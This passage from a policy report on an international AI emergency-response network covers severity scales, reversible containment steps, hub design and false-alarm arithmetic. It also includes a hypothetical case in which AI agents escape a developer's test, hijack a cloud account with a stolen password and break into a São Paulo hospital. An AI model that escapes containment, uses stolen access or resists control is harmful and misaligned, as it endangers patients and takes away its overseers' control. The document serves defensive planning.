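The playbook's influence on current policy is uncertain. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA had been absent from public discussion of the task force building the new reporting system. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure companies without CISA. If the task force writes its own procedures, companies may have two sets to follow in an emergency.

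### The parts a network needs

Every member needs a duty contact who answers at any hour. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency. An untrained operator might send a report of a strange AI agent to a fraud department. The network's coordinator would need the same training and a way to check who is calling.

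Members also need a shared severity scale, and existing scales measure different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has five levels, based mainly on how common and serious a behaviour has become across many systems. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes between deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, based on how severe and lasting the event is. Neither scale includes immediate actions for a duty officer, so an emergency scale should tie each level to particular actions and to the people who must be told.

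The scale should also count related incidents together. If agents break into ten clinics and do minor damage at each, ten separate reports might all fall below the emergency threshold. Gomez and colleagues would combine incidents that share a root cause before rating them, as European rules for banks already require for computer failures.

Handling rules should limit what members collect as well as who can read it. Mehta would keep model weights, user data and commercially sensitive details out of the reports, which would also reduce the damage if someone broke into the coordinator's files.

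Speed depends most on what members may do without asking. In late November 2026, CISA warned that new hacking tools built on AI agents use familiar methods but let attackers work faster and reach more targets, according to Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. Days later, Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported that CISA wanted defenders to contain such attacks more quickly. Members can prepare by agreeing on a list of actions that a duty officer may take alone. Gekker and colleagues suggest several that would suit a developer:

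- cutting off an account's access to a model
- isolating the servers that run the model
- stopping customers from retraining it
- returning to an earlier version known to be safe
- restricting what its agents can do

The developer can undo all of these. Deleting a model or shutting down a data centre should not be on the list.

The network then has to practise. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that government agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because plans and checklists do not reveal every weakness. An AI network could start with unannounced calls at night, then ask a member to actually suspend a test account. Mehta proposes measuring how long participants take to sort a report, how many adopt the recommended fix, how long the intruder stays inside and how good the disclosures are. Members could move on to harder scenarios, such as one from RAND in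 which an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies.

Finally, members need a rule for handing governments the decisions that companies should not take alone, such as cutting off an essential service, using force or accusing a foreign state. The rule has to name an official in each country, because it is not always obvious who is responsible for an AI danger. O'Brien and colleagues found that no US agency was clearly responsible for deceptive or autonomous models. The rule should also cover what happens if the official does not answer. Companies could continue with actions they can undo, but would have to wait for an answer before doing anything more drastic.

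Chatham House suggests that international organisations prepare procedures they can start without waiting for states to agree. The UN's technology office, for example, could write one for AI incidents that cross borders. This would help countries that have no agreement with the developer's home government.

### One hub or 190 links?

If every member of a 20-member network dealt directly with every other, the network would need 190 working links (20 × 19 ÷ 2, since each link joins two members). If all the members went through a central hub, it would need only 20.

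The number of links matters because each one needs maintenance as people change jobs, telephone numbers stop working and encryption keys expire. If a test call takes ten minutes, checking the direct network's 190 links takes almost 32 hours, while checking the hub's 20 takes less than three and a half. A new member would need 20 new links in the direct network but only one with a hub. A hub also receives every report, so its staff could notice that a hospital and a cloud provider were describing the same agent.

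A hub is a single point of failure. If its systems go down or its duty officer falls asleep, members can't reach each other through it. An attacker who gets inside could read every member's reports or send false warnings in the hub's name. A court or government could also order it to stop helping a particular country.

Members can reduce this risk by keeping an offline copy of the whole contact list, with everyone's encryption keys, and calling one another directly if the hub does not answer within ten minutes. O'Brien and colleagues likewise expect direct contacts to continue alongside their coordinator. A backup hub in another country would protect against legal orders as well as power cuts. Members would normally communicate through the main hub but would also practise working without it.

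### Why first actions should be reversible

Most alarms will be false, even if the people and software checking them are fairly good. Suppose the network receives 200 alerts a year, of which two are genuine emergencies, and an initial test flags 90% of the genuine ones and 10% of the others.

| | Alerts per year | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 2 | 1.8 |
| False | 198 | 19.8 |
| Total | 200 | 21.6 |

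Only 1.8 of the 21.6 flagged alerts, or one in twelve, are genuine. The test wrongly flags only 10% of false alerts, but false alerts are far more common than genuine ones.

Acting on every flag therefore makes sense only if a mistaken action costs less than one-eleventh of the harm that the same action prevents in a real emergency. Suppose quick action could prevent $5 million in damage in a real emergency. If pausing one customer's account for a few hours costs $100,000, eleven mistaken pauses cost $1.1 million, so pausing is worthwhile. If shutting down the developer's whole service costs $2 million, eleven mistaken shutdowns cost $22 million, and the network does more harm than good.

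A second check that is as accurate as the first and uses different evidence leaves about 1.6 genuine alerts and 2 false ones, so nearly half are real. A more disruptive action may then be reasonable. The second check would be much less useful if it relied on the same logs, because it would tend to repeat the same mistakes. Companies in a network can provide different evidence, since a cloud provider's records are separate from the victim's.

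The network should take minor precautions after the first check, because requiring both checks to confirm an emergency would miss 19% of real ones, compared with 10% for the first check alone. A duty officer could pause an account after the first check and consider stopping a whole service after the second. Accounts that hospitals or emergency services rely on should be exempt from automatic pauses, since even an hour's interruption could hurt someone.

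*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes responses to accidents from responses to an AI system that deliberately resists control. Accidents call for circuit-breakers, which act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. A resisting system calls for stronger measures that officials authorise step by step, up to shutting down electricity supplies in the worst case. This approach is sensible for extreme events. Responders may not know in the first hour which kind they face, but they can start with the circuit-breaker in both cases.

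Ending a pause can also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts responders back where they started. A pause should therefore have a review deadline, and an account linked to an attack should stay suspended if the reviewer misses it.

### An invented emergency, from hour 0 to hour 72

In a hypothetical case, an American developer is testing an unreleased model on a Saturday night. Agents running on the model escape from the test and use a stolen password to take over a company's account with an American cloud provider. From there, they break into the computers of a hospital in São Paulo. The network includes the developer, the cloud provider, a model-hosting platform, a chip firm and the US and Brazilian governments' response teams. The hospital is not a member, but Brazil's team serves it.

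| Hour | Decision | Who may take it | Where it could stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital sees an intruder copying passwords. Should it disconnect the affected computers? | The hospital's duty manager | Nobody on shift knows which computers patients depend on |
| 1 | Should Brazil's team send the intruder's address and file signatures to the hub? | The team's duty officer | The officer needs a ministry's permission to send them abroad |
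| 2 | The hub asks every member about the address, and the cloud provider recognises it. Should the provider suspend the account? | The provider's duty engineer, with a review after four hours | The account belongs to a respectable company |
| 3 | The provider's records show the machines contacting the developer's model. Should the developer stop its tests? | The developer's duty officer | A research manager wants proof first |
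| 5 | The developer confirms that the agents are its own. Should Washington tell Brazil that the attack was an accident? | The US government | Officials want to finish investigating |
| 8 | The attack resumes through a relay that hides its source. The agents had set up an open-weight model from the hosting platform on other machines. Should the platform search its download records and share them? | The platform's duty officer, within limits its lawyers set beforehand | Thousands of people downloaded the model, and privacy law protects them |
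| 12 | Files the agents left at the cloud provider list the serial numbers of the other machines' chips. Should the chip firm name the buyer? | The chip firm's duty contact, after checking that the request is official | The buyer was a reseller whose office is closed until Monday |
| 36 | The reseller names a data centre in Brazil that also processes test results for several hospitals. Should Brazil disconnect it? | The Brazilian government | The owner refuses, and police need a court order |
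| 42 | Police and engineers isolate the affected machines. Should the hub warn organisations outside the network? | The hub, through national response teams | The developer has marked its evidence as confidential |
| 72 | Nobody has seen the agents for 30 hours. Can the emergency end? | Both governments, on the hub's advice | Nobody agreed beforehand what counts as the end |

The network identifies the source of the first attack in about three hours, compared with the week OpenAI and Hugging Face needed in July. It is faster because the hub can ask every member the same question at once, and because the cloud provider's records point to the developer.

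At hour 2, the cloud engineer can act without being sure the address is right. The hospital has confirmed a break-in, and the engineer can suspend one account, save a copy of its machines for investigators and restore everything if the address is wrong. At hour 3, the developer has stronger grounds to stop its tests, because the hospital's and the cloud provider's records agree.

Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria, both governments are brought in as soon as the loss of control is confirmed at hour 5, even if the harm has not yet been measured. The developer can tell Brazil's team what the agents did, but only the US government can officially assure Brazil that the United States did not order the attack. It could say that the agents appear to have acted without instructions and promise an update within six hours. If it waited until it was certain, Brazilian officials would have to plan for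 a hostile act in the meantime.

At hour 8, the hosting platform can help more by sharing its download records than by withdrawing the open-weight model. The records might show which machines downloaded the model shortly before the attack resumed, though in this case they lead only to the relay.

The longest delay is from hour 12 to hour 36, when everyone is waiting for the reseller because the chip firm's records stop at the first buyer. The US government could shorten the wait by sending someone to find the reseller's owner on Sunday. But if the chips had changed hands several times, the search could take weeks, and Brazil's team would have to concentrate on protecting hospitals.

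Brazil faces the hardest decision at hour 36. Leaving the data centre connected lets the attack continue, but disconnecting it could delay urgent test results. Engineers may be able to isolate only the affected machines, as they do here, but officials should also ask the hospitals how long they can manage without the service. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are more likely to authorise a shutdown when they know essential services can cope. Brazil would be freer to disconnect the data centre if the hospitals had practised working on paper.

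At hour 42, the hub would have to override the developer's confidentiality label to warn other victims. It could limit the release to the addresses and file signatures, and keep details of the unreleased model private.

The agents may have left inactive copies elsewhere, so thirty quiet hours do not prove that they are gone. The governments could end the emergency at hour 72 if every known machine were isolated, the victims had replaced their stolen passwords and members had searched their records for the same traces. The hub would keep watching for 30 days, with a named person in charge. Ending the emergency should not allow the developer to restart its tests. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, and outside reviewers should confirm that this developer has done so.
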